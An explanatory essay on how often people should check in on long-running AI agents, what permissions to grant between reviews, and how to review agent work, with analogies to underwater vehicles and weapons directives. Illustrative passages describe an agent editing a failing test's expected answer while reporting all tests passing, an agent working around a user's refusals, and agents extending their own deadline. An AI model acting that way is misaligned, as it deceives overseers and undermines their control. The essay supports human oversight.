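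The ratio is 3 when both methods reset instantly. Åström and Bernhardsson also give a ratio of 4.7, which compares an instant reset at the threshold with a more gradual correction on the fixed schedule. Triggering has a greater advantage when existing error produces more error and contacts are far apart. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* later proved that, in the one-dimensional case, no other event-triggered rule does better if it uses only past information and makes the same average number of contacts.

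Most work can go wrong in more than one way. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (2017) shows that when error wanders randomly in several dimensions, triggering still always beats a fixed schedule, but it achieves the full gain only when nearly all the error lies in one dimension. If n independent errors wander equally fast, the derivation above gives a ratio of 1 + 2/n, which is 2 for two errors and only 1.2 for ten.

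### Faults that set off no trigger

The threshold rule also assumes that something on board measures the error exactly. A vehicle that could measure its own navigation error would correct it without needing to surface for a position fix. Likewise, an AI agent that knew it had misread its instructions would reread them. Real triggers have to rely on indirect signs of error, such as a failed sensor, a low battery, a test that stops passing or a budget that runs out early.

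These signs are still useful. *Long-duration Autonomy for Open Ocean Exploration* (Dallolio, Bertino and colleagues) describes the AutoNaut, a wave-powered surface vehicle with a separate low-level computer that diagnoses faults, reports them to shore and can take over the steering. But a trigger misses any fault that the agent and its monitors cannot sense, such as the Autosub's faulty compass.

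Monitors for software agents have similar blind spots. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested LivePlan, a monitor that intervenes when an agent's actions match fixed patterns, such as looping. In 35 of the 152 tasks that the agent failed, its actions never triggered a rule. The agent had changed the wrong part of the program, made a faulty repair or fixed only part of the problem, but its sequence of actions looked normal. In the other 117 tasks, the agent triggered a rule and still failed, so intervening does not guarantee success.

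A remote supervisor therefore cannot tell from silence whether an agent is healthy or has an undetectable fault. *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) analyses a rule under which a sensor reports only when a quantity enters a range it has not reached before. Under this rule, silence means that the quantity is still within a range it has already reached, but a supervisor can conclude this only if the sensor works and measures the right thing.

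### A trigger with a maximum interval

The remedy is to combine a trigger with a deadline. The agent checks in as soon as a trigger fires, and a person reviews the work anyway once a maximum interval has passed since the last full review. MarineLink's *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* describes a version of this on nupiri muka, an underwater vehicle that worked beneath the Sørsdal glacier in Antarctica. If a sensor fails, the vehicle can switch to a backup or return home. Each section of the mission also has a timer and a geographical boundary, which can reveal a problem even when no sensor has reported a fault.

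The square-root rule can set the maximum interval if its fault rate includes only the faults that triggers miss. If triggers reliably catch three quarters of all faults, that rate is a quarter of the total, so the best interval doubles.

Triggered check-ins may also need a minimum interval. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* notes that any real event-triggered system requires a minimum time between events, and finds that such systems can still outperform a fixed schedule. People will soon ignore an agent that interrupts them eight times in an hour. The agent can save minor questions for one message an hour and send urgent ones immediately.

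Suppose an agent has 48 hours to rewrite a company's billing software. Each check-in takes 15 minutes. Hidden faults occur once every 100 hours on average, and each wastes all the work done from then until someone finds it. The best interval between check-ins is √(2 × 0.25 × 100), or about 7 hours. The supervisor expects hidden faults to be four times as common in the first few hours, when the agent is most likely to misunderstand the job, so the best interval for that period is about 3.5 hours. The supervisor holds the first review even earlier, after one hour, so that the agent's first stretch of work is a short trial.

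| Check-in | Hours worked | Gap | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 13:00 | 1 | 1 hour | Trial leg |
| Monday 16:30 | 4.5 | 3.5 hours | Higher fault rate at the start |
| Monday 22:00 | 10 | 5.5 hours | Last review before the night |
| Tuesday 08:00 | 20 | 10 hours | Supervisor asleep; the maximum interval |
| Tuesday 15:00 | 27 | 7 hours | Best interval |
| Tuesday 22:00 | 34 | 7 hours | Best interval |
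| Wednesday 08:00 | 44 | 10 hours | Supervisor asleep; the maximum interval |
| Wednesday 12:00 | 48 | 4 hours | Time for repairs before the final review |

The eight check-ins take two hours in total, and hidden faults waste about two more on average. A single check-in at the end would take only a quarter of an hour, but hidden faults would waste about 14 hours. The two check-ins on Monday afternoon take half an hour and save a little over an hour. The ten-hour gaps at night raise the time lost per hour to check-ins and hidden faults by only about 6 per cent compared with seven-hour gaps.

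Eight equal gaps of six hours would lose about as much time as this schedule, but someone would have to review the work at midnight and 6 a.m. on both nights, and a tired reviewer would probably miss more. With these figures, the main advantage of unequal gaps is that they fit a person's day.

Certain events can also trigger a check-in before the next scheduled one. For example, the agent might stop and make contact if a test that used to pass still fails after two attempts to fix it, if it repeats the same action five times, or if it has used up the budget for the current interval. Where possible, a separate program should watch for these events, since an agent that has lost track of its task may not notice them.

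If a review finds a serious fault, the next review follows 3.5 hours later. The supervisor returns to the planned times only once a review finds the work sound. If a review finds a serious fault at 22:00, the next would fall at 01:30, so it makes more sense to pause the agent until morning.

A triggered contact should not postpone the next check-in unless the supervisor does a full review. If the agent calls at hour 24 about a failing test and the supervisor spends two minutes answering, nobody has reviewed the rest of the work, so the check-in at hour 27 should still go ahead.

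## Deciding what the agent may do between check-ins

The 48-hour schedule for the billing software is based on the assumption that a hidden fault only wastes the agent's work. That depends on the agent's standing permissions. If the agent can also issue refunds or delete customer records, it can do much more damage in the same ten hours overnight. A supervisor therefore has to choose the interval and the permissions together.

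### How permissions and interval trade off

Some damage builds up until somebody finds the fault. With λ faults an hour, each costing d an hour until someone finds it, the square-root rule puts the average loss at λdT/2 an hour. Over an interval of T hours, the expected loss is therefore:

λdT²/2

If a fault occurs once every 400 hours on average, destroys one hour's work for each hour it runs, and the supervisor checks in every 20 hours, the expected loss between check-ins is 0.5 hours of work. Doubling the interval to 40 hours would quadruple the loss to 2 hours, because there would be twice as many faults and each would run twice as long on average. But if the supervisor also cuts the damage a fault can do per hour to a quarter, the expected loss stays at 0.5 hours.

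For example, a shop whose agent sets prices could allow changes of up to 5 per cent instead of 20, so that the shop loses at most a quarter as much on each wrongly priced sale. Under the square-root rule, the best interval between check-ins then doubles from 20 hours to 40. Extending it to 80 hours would require cutting the damage rate to one sixteenth of its original level.

The expected loss from irreversible acts follows a different formula. When an agent deletes the only copy of a database, for example, the harm, M, happens all at once, and a later check-in cannot reduce it. If such acts occur at a rate of r an hour, the expected loss over an interval of T hours is rTM.

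Dividing by T gives an expected loss of rM per hour, whatever the interval. Over 1,000 hours of work, the agent does the same expected harm whether the supervisor reviews it every hour or every week. More frequent reviews help only if they reveal the agent's plan, or an earlier mistake, before the harmful act. Otherwise the supervisor has to reduce r or M by changing what the agent may do.

### Why an average can mislead

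Suppose an agent commits a disastrous act once every 400,000 hours on average, and each one destroys 10,000 hours of work, about five years of one person's working time. Over 20 hours, the agent has a 1 in 20,000 chance of committing such an act, so the expected loss is 0.5 hours. The expected loss was the same in the first example, but there it came from a 5 per cent chance of a fault that wasted about ten hours.

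Most organisations could treat the first loss as a routine expense. The second could close a small company before later successes could offset it, so the average result is less useful to a company that might not survive the worst one.

Averages can also mislead when quality declines gradually. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) defines "autonomy time" as the expected time a system can run without human intervention before its quality falls below a set minimum. Its model assumes that quality declines at a steady rate, with random variation. If an agent starts at 95 per cent, loses half a point an hour and must stay above 85 per cent, its average autonomy time is 20 hours. But if random variation typically adds or removes two points in an hour, about 65 per cent of runs fall below the minimum within those 20 hours. A few very long runs raise the average, so a supervisor who checked in every 20 hours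 would be too late more often than not.

### Acts that should wait for a person

A person should approve an irreversible action before the agent takes it, because even frequent check-ins do little to prevent one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that if an action becomes irreversible when software goes live, a review after that point can only document the result. Jarmak lets agents restart services without asking, but requires fresh confirmation every time before they delete a branch of the code or overwrite its shared history.

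A saved state doesn't remove the need for approval, because restoring an agent's own files cannot undo a payment or recall a message. For the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner", restoring the files would not have changed the name back. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may send the same payment twice. Conventional software can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but an AI agent writes the request afresh each time, so the second request may not match the first.

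In a study of 95 failed runs, only 35 were judged fixable by restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Approval takes time, so a supervisor has to choose which acts need it. Suppose each approval takes two minutes, one proposed act in a thousand is wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. The reviewer then works an average of about 67 hours for each wrong act caught, so asking is worthwhile if a wrong act would do more harm than losing that much time. If it would do less, the agent can go ahead and a person can review the act later. An act that could ruin the organisation should wait for approval regardless of this average.

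Irreversible actions may be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and found that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would need about four approvals if every irreversible action required one. The estimate is rough because Claude classified each action in isolation. Some irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, may also do little harm.

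The agent can keep working while it waits for a check-in. For example, it can write emails and queue them for a person to send at the next one. With a 20-hour interval, an email would wait ten hours on average, so urgent emails need to trigger contact with a person sooner.

Designers can also make some acts reversible. The agent might move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or work on a copy of the database. A mistake then does harm only until someone finds it, and check-ins can shorten that time. But the holding period has to be longer than the interval between check-ins. If the folder empties after 24 hours and nobody looks for 40, some files could be permanently deleted before anyone sees the mistake. The holding period should last for several intervals if a reviewer could miss the mistake the first time.

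### Limits a designer can set

The Autosub's health monitor checks the vehicle against preset limits on its depth, position and equipment. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a comparable set of limits for AI agents, which they call a "behavioral envelope". The table pairs undersea limits with their counterparts for AI agents.

| Limit | Undersea vehicle | AI agent |
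|---|---|---|
| Place | A boundary on the map | Named folders, databases and accounts |
| Depth or network reach | Maximum depth and minimum height above the seabed | Approved websites, services and other agents |
| Duration | A timer on each section of the mission | A maximum running time and access that expires |
| Energy or spending | Battery capacity, with a reserve for the return | Caps on money and on calls to the AI model |
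| Allowed actions | Planned manoeuvres, some only after a command from a person | A list of tools, with separate rights to read and to change data |
| Conditions that force a stop | Excessive pitch or roll, or a serious equipment fault | Repeated errors, or an attempt to exceed another limit |

Limits on place and reach mainly reduce M. An agent that cannot connect to the payment system cannot misuse it, however badly it misunderstands its task. In a sample specification by Luo and Leon-Garcia, a research agent can search files and fetch web pages, and a separate writing agent can read files and write notes but cannot go online. These limits also have to account for combinations of permitted actions. An agent that may read customer records and open any web address could leak a record by putting it in the address.

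A vehicle's equipment partly determines its limits on duration and energy. Furlong and colleagues give an endurance of up to 72 hours for the under-ice Autosub and up to six months for the long-range version. When the battery is empty, the mission ends whether or not anyone has intervened. An AI agent has no battery and can continue as long as somebody pays for the computing, so a designer has to set the limit. The sample specification allows 180 seconds, one US dollar and 40 calls to the model.

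A spending cap also limits how much money an agent can waste, however late the next check-in is. The cap has to apply to the combined spending of all agents in the group. If an agent may start three helpers, and each of those may start three more, a cap of $50 per agent allows the 13 of them to spend $650.

Access should have a time limit as well. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had their access, and 19 per cent used keys that never expired. Some agents run only once a quarter, so an inactive agent hasn't always been forgotten. A simple remedy is for permissions to expire at the next check-in unless a person renews them.

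An agent can be allowed fewer actions when nobody is watching. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that begins choosing its own tasks after its user has been away for 30 minutes. In the overnight session it reports, the agent was allowed to inspect files, write reports, build tools and carry out reversible maintenance on the local machine. The policy prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes to the system.

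*Atlas* (2026) describes an unattended mode for long research runs in which every tool runs without approval and the agent's instructions forbid it to ask questions that would block its progress. This is reasonable only if none of the tools can do serious harm, because the agent will not ask anyone before using them.

Permissions can also widen during a run. In a simplified control plan that Furlong and colleagues describe, the Autosub dives to its first target depth and begins its survey only after it receives a "go" command. Similarly, an AI agent could start with permission to read a database and gain permission to change it once a person has approved its plan.

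A limit works only if something other than the agent enforces it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five long runs by research agents under a time limit. In three of them, after the software condensed the agent's conversation to save space, the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers took these timings from a separate management program. The extra minutes did no harm, but a similar mistake about the agent's budget could do real damage.

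Enforcement by other software can fail too. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions that needed human approval, and an audit found that some scripts let actions through when a required component was missing. A designer should test for this by removing the component in a safe environment, then proposing an action and refusing it.

Luo and Leon-Garcia use a separate program with fixed rules to check proposed changes, so the software that coordinates the agents cannot expand its own permissions. They ran their prototype 150 times, with an automatic script giving all the approvals, so the runs show that the system can intercept an action but not whether a person would make the right decision about it.

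### Time and area limits in weapons rules

Rules for autonomous weapons also combine limits on time and area with human control. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. In the 2012 version, this requirement covered only time.

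The directive sets no maximum time or area, so how strict the limit is depends on the commander. It also excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities, so it does not govern a survey vehicle or a software agent.

The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It wants binding international rules that prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects and those designed or used to target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. One purpose of the limits on duration and area is to let a person exercise judgement over a specific attack.

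Limiting both the area and the duration reduces the number of people who arrive unexpectedly. If people enter at a steady rate, the number who arrive after the commander's last assessment is proportional to the area multiplied by the time since then. Halving the area therefore allows twice the duration for the same number of unexpected arrivals.

Human Rights Watch and other critics consider the US directive too weak. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining them, and senior officials can waive part of the review process when the military need is urgent. Supporters of flexible wording reply that the right level of control varies between weapons, because a system that defends a ship against missiles may have only seconds to act. The United States has also long argued that the existing laws of war are adequate.

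A single time limit for all weapons would make little sense, because a weapon that operates for a day over empty sea may endanger fewer people than one that operates for ten minutes over a town. The Red Cross proposal largely avoids this problem because it combines limits on time, area, target and situation. The critics have a stronger objection to the directive's reliance on intentions, because nobody can check whether a weapon stayed within the intended time and area unless the commander recorded them beforehand. The same problem arises when a supervisor means an AI agent to work only until morning but never sets a limit.

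### How long deployed agents run

Most organisations have given their agents little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents that were in use or in trials. Of the 60 who said how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68 per cent put it at ten or fewer, and 47 per cent at fewer than five.

The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them had their agents follow a workflow that people had laid out in advance. The only team that allowed unrestricted exploration confined the agent to a test environment with strict automatic checks. Another team's agent could write reports on software faults but could not change the live system.

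The data come from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Many respondents also came from the researchers' own professional networks. The number of steps is also a poor measure of time, since ten steps could take a minute or an hour.

Anthropic has measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works in a single turn, which lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

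Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude took about ten actions per user instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about eight when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises data on coding agents in which the median session lasted 4.2 minutes and the mean was 62.6 minutes. A small share of sessions therefore accounts for most of the hours, and those are the sessions where a check-in schedule matters.

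Figures on task size can mislead readers about how long agents run because, like time horizons, they refer to the time a person would need to do the work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70 per cent of users of Codex, its coding agent, set it a task that would take a person over an hour. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives 25.6 per cent for tasks of more than eight hours. An AI model estimated these times from a small sample of users.

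Some runs are much longer. The five research agents with a time limit worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a first draft, without receiving research advice or asking for permission. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a system that ran machine-learning experiments for more than 30 days. People gave it new instructions about every three to five days.

In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the advertising company says that its coding agents have worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. The article gives no measurements to support this, and some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

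Nobody has published a reliable count of long unattended runs. Anthropic's time and action figures for Claude Code come from interactive sessions, but the company says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. Agents are most likely to work all night in non-interactive use, so the published figures probably understate how long they run unattended.

### Widening the limits on evidence

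Tight limits can waste more time than they save. In the original example, an agent checked at the best interval loses 5 hours in every 100 to check-ins and faults. Cutting the damage rate to a quarter reduces that loss to 2.5 hours. If the restriction slows the agent's useful work by more than 2.5 per cent, the supervisor is better off without it. This is a strong objection to limiting work that people can easily redo, but not to limiting acts that could be disastrous.

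Anthropic argues that agents could already handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The longest turns also grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that model capability was not the only limit on autonomy. But Anthropic sells the agent, and its staff know it unusually well. Higher success on typical work is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

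Users already grant wider permissions as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to watching for trouble. That works while the user is at the desk, but nobody is there to interrupt the agent if it runs overnight with the same permissions.

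Jarmak recommends widening permissions for one type of action at a time, with a separate record for each, because hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely change passwords. The record should include proposals that people rejected or corrected, not just those they approved. If a reviewer approves every database query but always has to fix its date range first, the approval rate is 100 per cent, yet the agent would repeat the error without review. Jarmak acknowledges that little research supports this advice, and calls the practices defaults to test.

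How much evidence is needed depends on the possible harm. After n acts without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent with a clean record of 300 acts could therefore have a failure rate of 1 per cent. If each failure loses ten hours of work, the expected loss is at most 0.1 hours per act, which may be acceptable. If each failure loses 10,000 hours, the agent would need 300,000 clean acts to meet the same standard. Few agents will ever build up such a record, so Jarmak permanently requires human approval for acts of this kind.

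Automatic checks can make wider permissions safer between check-ins. Deep Researcher Agent had to give every experiment a short trial run before the full one, and this caught problems in 18 per cent of planned experiments. Most were simple faults, such as missing software components or conflicting settings. A trial run would not catch an experiment that ran perfectly but answered the wrong question.

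Limits also need to be revised as agents improve. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of such tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. A limit based on the March results could be too tight by October, but agents still failed or needed help with more than half of the tasks in both groups.

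Supervisors can seldom rely on published tests to decide how much an agent may do between check-ins. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI 'agents'* (2026) reports on a study of 30 agents by researchers at Cambridge and other universities. The developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. An organisation's own record with an agent is usually a better guide, but a change to the model or its instructions can make that record out of date. After such a change, the supervisor should return to narrower permissions until the new version has a record of its own.

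## Running the check-in and planning for silence

A careful schedule and tight permissions do little good if the reviewer learns nothing from the check-in or nobody attends it. Before the work starts, supervisors need a procedure for the review and a rule for what the agent does if nobody responds.

### The review, step by step

The reviewer first uses a source the agent does not control to establish where the agent is, and compares this with the agent's account. The reviewer then inspects what the agent has done since the last check-in before deciding whether to let it continue, correct it, return the work to a saved state, or stop it. The review ends when the reviewer has confirmed that the agent received the new orders.

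| Step | Undersea vehicle | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Establish where it is | Satellite position fix | The actual files or running program; tests that the agent did not write |
| Compare with its own account | Estimated position and health data, such as battery level and leaks | Its summary and its list of open questions |
| Inspect what it did | A sample of the science data, and the mission log | Records of its actions and spending, kept by other software |
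| Decide | Resume, change the plan or end the mission | Continue, correct, restore a saved state or stop |
| Confirm the orders | The plan now stored on board | The instructions and limits now in force |

The reviewer should check the outside source before reading the agent's account, because the account shapes what they look for. Someone who has just read that all 400 invoices were processed correctly will probably open one or two and see what they expect.

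A real check-in can be short. Rutgers (2025), a US university that operates gliders, has a log of one from 7 May 2025. A glider called ru38, of the widely used Slocum make, surfaced in the Gulf of Mexico and connected by satellite. The log opens with a position fix less than a minute old, followed by the battery voltage and the leak detector readings. The glider was heading for a waypoint 245 km away, almost due east. Its equipment had produced no errors, ten warnings and about 700 minor "oddities". The glider had also aborted a mission in April after going too deep.

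None of the health data looks alarming, but the current could carry the glider off its route. The glider calculates the current from the gap between its estimated position and the satellite fix. The current was 0.32 metres per second, nearly as fast as the glider's average speed of 0.36, and ran mostly southward across the planned route. A steady current of that strength would push the glider about 27 km sideways in a day. An operator can see this only by comparing the position fix with the plan.

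The operator had the glider send data, asked for the list of equipment warnings, and told the glider to resume. The log then recorded that the command had arrived. The check-in took about 11 minutes.

Suppose the AI agent rewriting a company's billing software reaches its check-in at 08:00 on Tuesday. The reviewer starts by running the new program for ten customers whose correct bills the company already knows. Nine bills match and one is too low. In its summary, the agent reports that every test passes and asks one question about old discount codes. The action records show that a test failed at 03:10 and that the agent then changed the expected answer in the test. The spending records show that the agent used half of the night's budget in the hour before that.

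The reviewer now knows roughly when the fault began and why the tests did not reveal it. If the mistake affected only one file, a correction would be enough. Here the agent has built on it for nearly five hours, so restoring the state saved at 03:00 makes more sense. The agent's instructions also have to change, or it may repeat the mistake. If the reviewer could not explain the low bill and the program was already charging customers, the right decision would be to stop.

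Developers also report that corrections do not always work. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that an agent rarely got back on track when given new directions in the middle of a task, and so would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

### Orders that do not arrive

A command can fail even when the link is working. In a log from 10 March 2026, Rutgers (2026) recorded a glider called sbu01 at the surface with a satellite connection. Someone on shore, or a script, sent text that included a command to change a GPS setting. The glider's software accepted only a few control keys at that point, so it rejected the first letter and discarded the rest. It did the same when the text arrived again a minute later. The glider then closed the connection to take a new position fix. Anyone who sent the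 command without reading the reply would have believed the setting had changed.

AI agents can also receive an order and look for a way around it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that refusing one action differs from ruling out a whole approach. An agent forbidden to open a password file might still try to get the password another way, unless the order forbids that too.

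It is therefore worth checking the effect of an important order soon after giving it. If an agent has just lost permission to edit the tests, the reviewer could run it for ten minutes and check the result before leaving for the day, much as an underwater vehicle might make a short dive after a repair.

### More activity than one person can read

An undersea vehicle can report only what fits through its satellite link. On 5 July 2025, according to another log from Rutgers (2025), the glider ru38 took about a minute to send two data files of 6,477 and 753 bytes. Its disk held 775 megabytes, which would have taken about eleven weeks to send at the same rate. No operator would want the whole disk, which holds more than one dive's data, but only a very small sample reaches the shore. The operator looked at the equipment warnings and sent the glider down again a little over three minutes after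 it had connected. Less than two days earlier, the glider had aborted a mission because of an error in the software that controls its dives.

A reviewer can easily get data from an AI agent, but somebody still has to read it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour, or nearly 25 hours of agent activity per person per day.

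Suppose an agent takes one action every 30 seconds and a person needs 15 seconds to read and understand each one. In 25 hours, the agent would take about 3,000 actions, and a reviewer would need more than 12 hours, or about one and a half working days, to read them. These rates are invented, but even at five seconds per action, reading a day's actions would take about half of every working day.

A reviewer with one hour could read 240 of the 3,000 actions, or 8 per cent.

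The agent's summary covers the whole day and takes perhaps five minutes to read. It is the best place to find open questions and changes of plan, but it is unreliable for finding mistakes because the agent leaves out any it didn't notice. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6 per cent of respondents had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing.

A random sample does not depend on what the agent considers important. If the reviewer reads a fraction f of all the actions and a fault affects k actions in total, the chance of seeing at least one bad action is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. If the reviewer reads 240 of 3,000 actions, or 8 per cent, the chance is 92 per cent for a fault that affects 30 actions and 57 per cent for one that affects ten. A single wrong deletion has an 8 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. Even if all 240 sampled actions are sound, as many as 37 of the 3,000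 could be bad, at 95 per cent confidence.

An independent test can cover all the work at once. For the billing software, a program could compare the total of the new bills with the old system's total in a few minutes. This would reveal any fault that changes the total, whether the agent made it once or a thousand times. But it would not show that the agent had copied customer records to an outside website, because nobody designed it to look for that.

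| Method | Time for 3,000 actions | Most likely to reveal | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | 5 minutes | Open questions and changes of plan | Mistakes the agent did not notice |
| Random sample of 240 actions | 1 hour | Mistakes that recur | A single harmful act |
| Independent test | A few minutes, plus the time to write it | Any fault that affects the tested result | Faults in anything nobody tested |
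| Search of the records for irreversible acts | 6 minutes | Deletions, payments and messages | Acts that look harmless in the records |

The last row assumes that 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, the share Anthropic found among its customers' agents. That would be 24 actions out of 3,000, few enough to read in full.

These methods miss different things, so a reviewer should combine them. Reading the summary, running the tests and checking the irreversible acts might take 20 minutes, which leaves 40 minutes to read 160 actions chosen at random. The chance of catching the fault that affects 30 actions falls from 92 to 81 per cent, but the reviewer has seen every deletion and payment and has tested the result. Random reading is most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for.

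More records do not help a reviewer who has no time to read them. In the same survey, 57.9 per cent of respondents wanted lasting logs of what agents had done, but 42.1 per cent said they sometimes skimped on reading an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

### How developers review agents' work

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents in their jobs. The developers tended to look for an efficient review instead of a complete one. Before the agent did any work, they set its limits and drew up a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and put most of their effort into checking the result.

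Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took four shortcuts in these reviews. They checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the changes for anything odd. And they tended to trust the agent when the work involved a programming language or software library they did not know.

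Each shortcut saves time and is sometimes reasonable. Tests are the strongest of the four, but only if they are independent. One developer has the agent run the tests and show the results, because results are easier to read than code. If the agent also wrote those tests, a misunderstanding of the task could affect both the tests and the code. Trusting the agent in areas the reviewer doesn't know well is the riskiest shortcut, because the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake there. Another developer gives two agents the same task and is more confident if they agree. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents can misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

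The interviews also help explain why reviews take so long. Developers found it harder to understand code they had not written. After asking for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. A supervisor who expects two rounds of fixes should therefore plan for three reviews. A list of every change since the last approved version makes the later reviews shorter.

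Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. This may be why they saw little need to watch the agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues call for studies of longer and more complex tasks, where a mistake has more time to spread before anyone reviews the result.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The figure covers the previous six months of work by its own researchers, and an AI classifier judged the outcomes. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without intervention, since researchers may also step in to save time or because they changed their minds. But OpenAI says that agents still need a lot of human steering to succeed, so agents left alone with tasks of this size will probably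 fail more often.

### How readily people approve

People who oversee agents also have to answer requests for permission, and they nearly always agree. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not show carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

An experiment commissioned by Anthropic had more worrying results. In it, 1,053 paid testers did a coding job, and one permission prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the total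 from 89 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic used these results to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not harm anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. But the decline over a session is hard to explain by the setting alone, and it matters for anyone who approves requests all day.

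Participants in a different experiment did much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

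Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of only 18 actions and found something questionable in more than a third of requests. Anthropic's testers had to recognise one dangerous command among many routine ones. The judgements also differed, because a dangerous command is a technical matter and a lounge pass is partly a matter of taste. Even in Yan's study, 30 of the 34 participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, while seven approved a public post about the user's travels.

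Another group in the study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing from "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, which left most decisions until later, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came up. Yan's result suggests that supervisors who write "ask me" beside every difficult case may later approve excessive actions.

What the prompt displays also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of file damage. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions without any prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The paper gives the example of a user approving a routine-looking command that runs a script, which can contain anything.

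People describe themselves as more careful than this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. They may be right about requests they consider risky, since 76.6 per cent said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain wider access.

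Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably because users changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong. Still, people seem more willing to object when they can see what the agent intends to do. A check-in with one plan and a short list of consequences is likely to get more thought than 50 separate commands.

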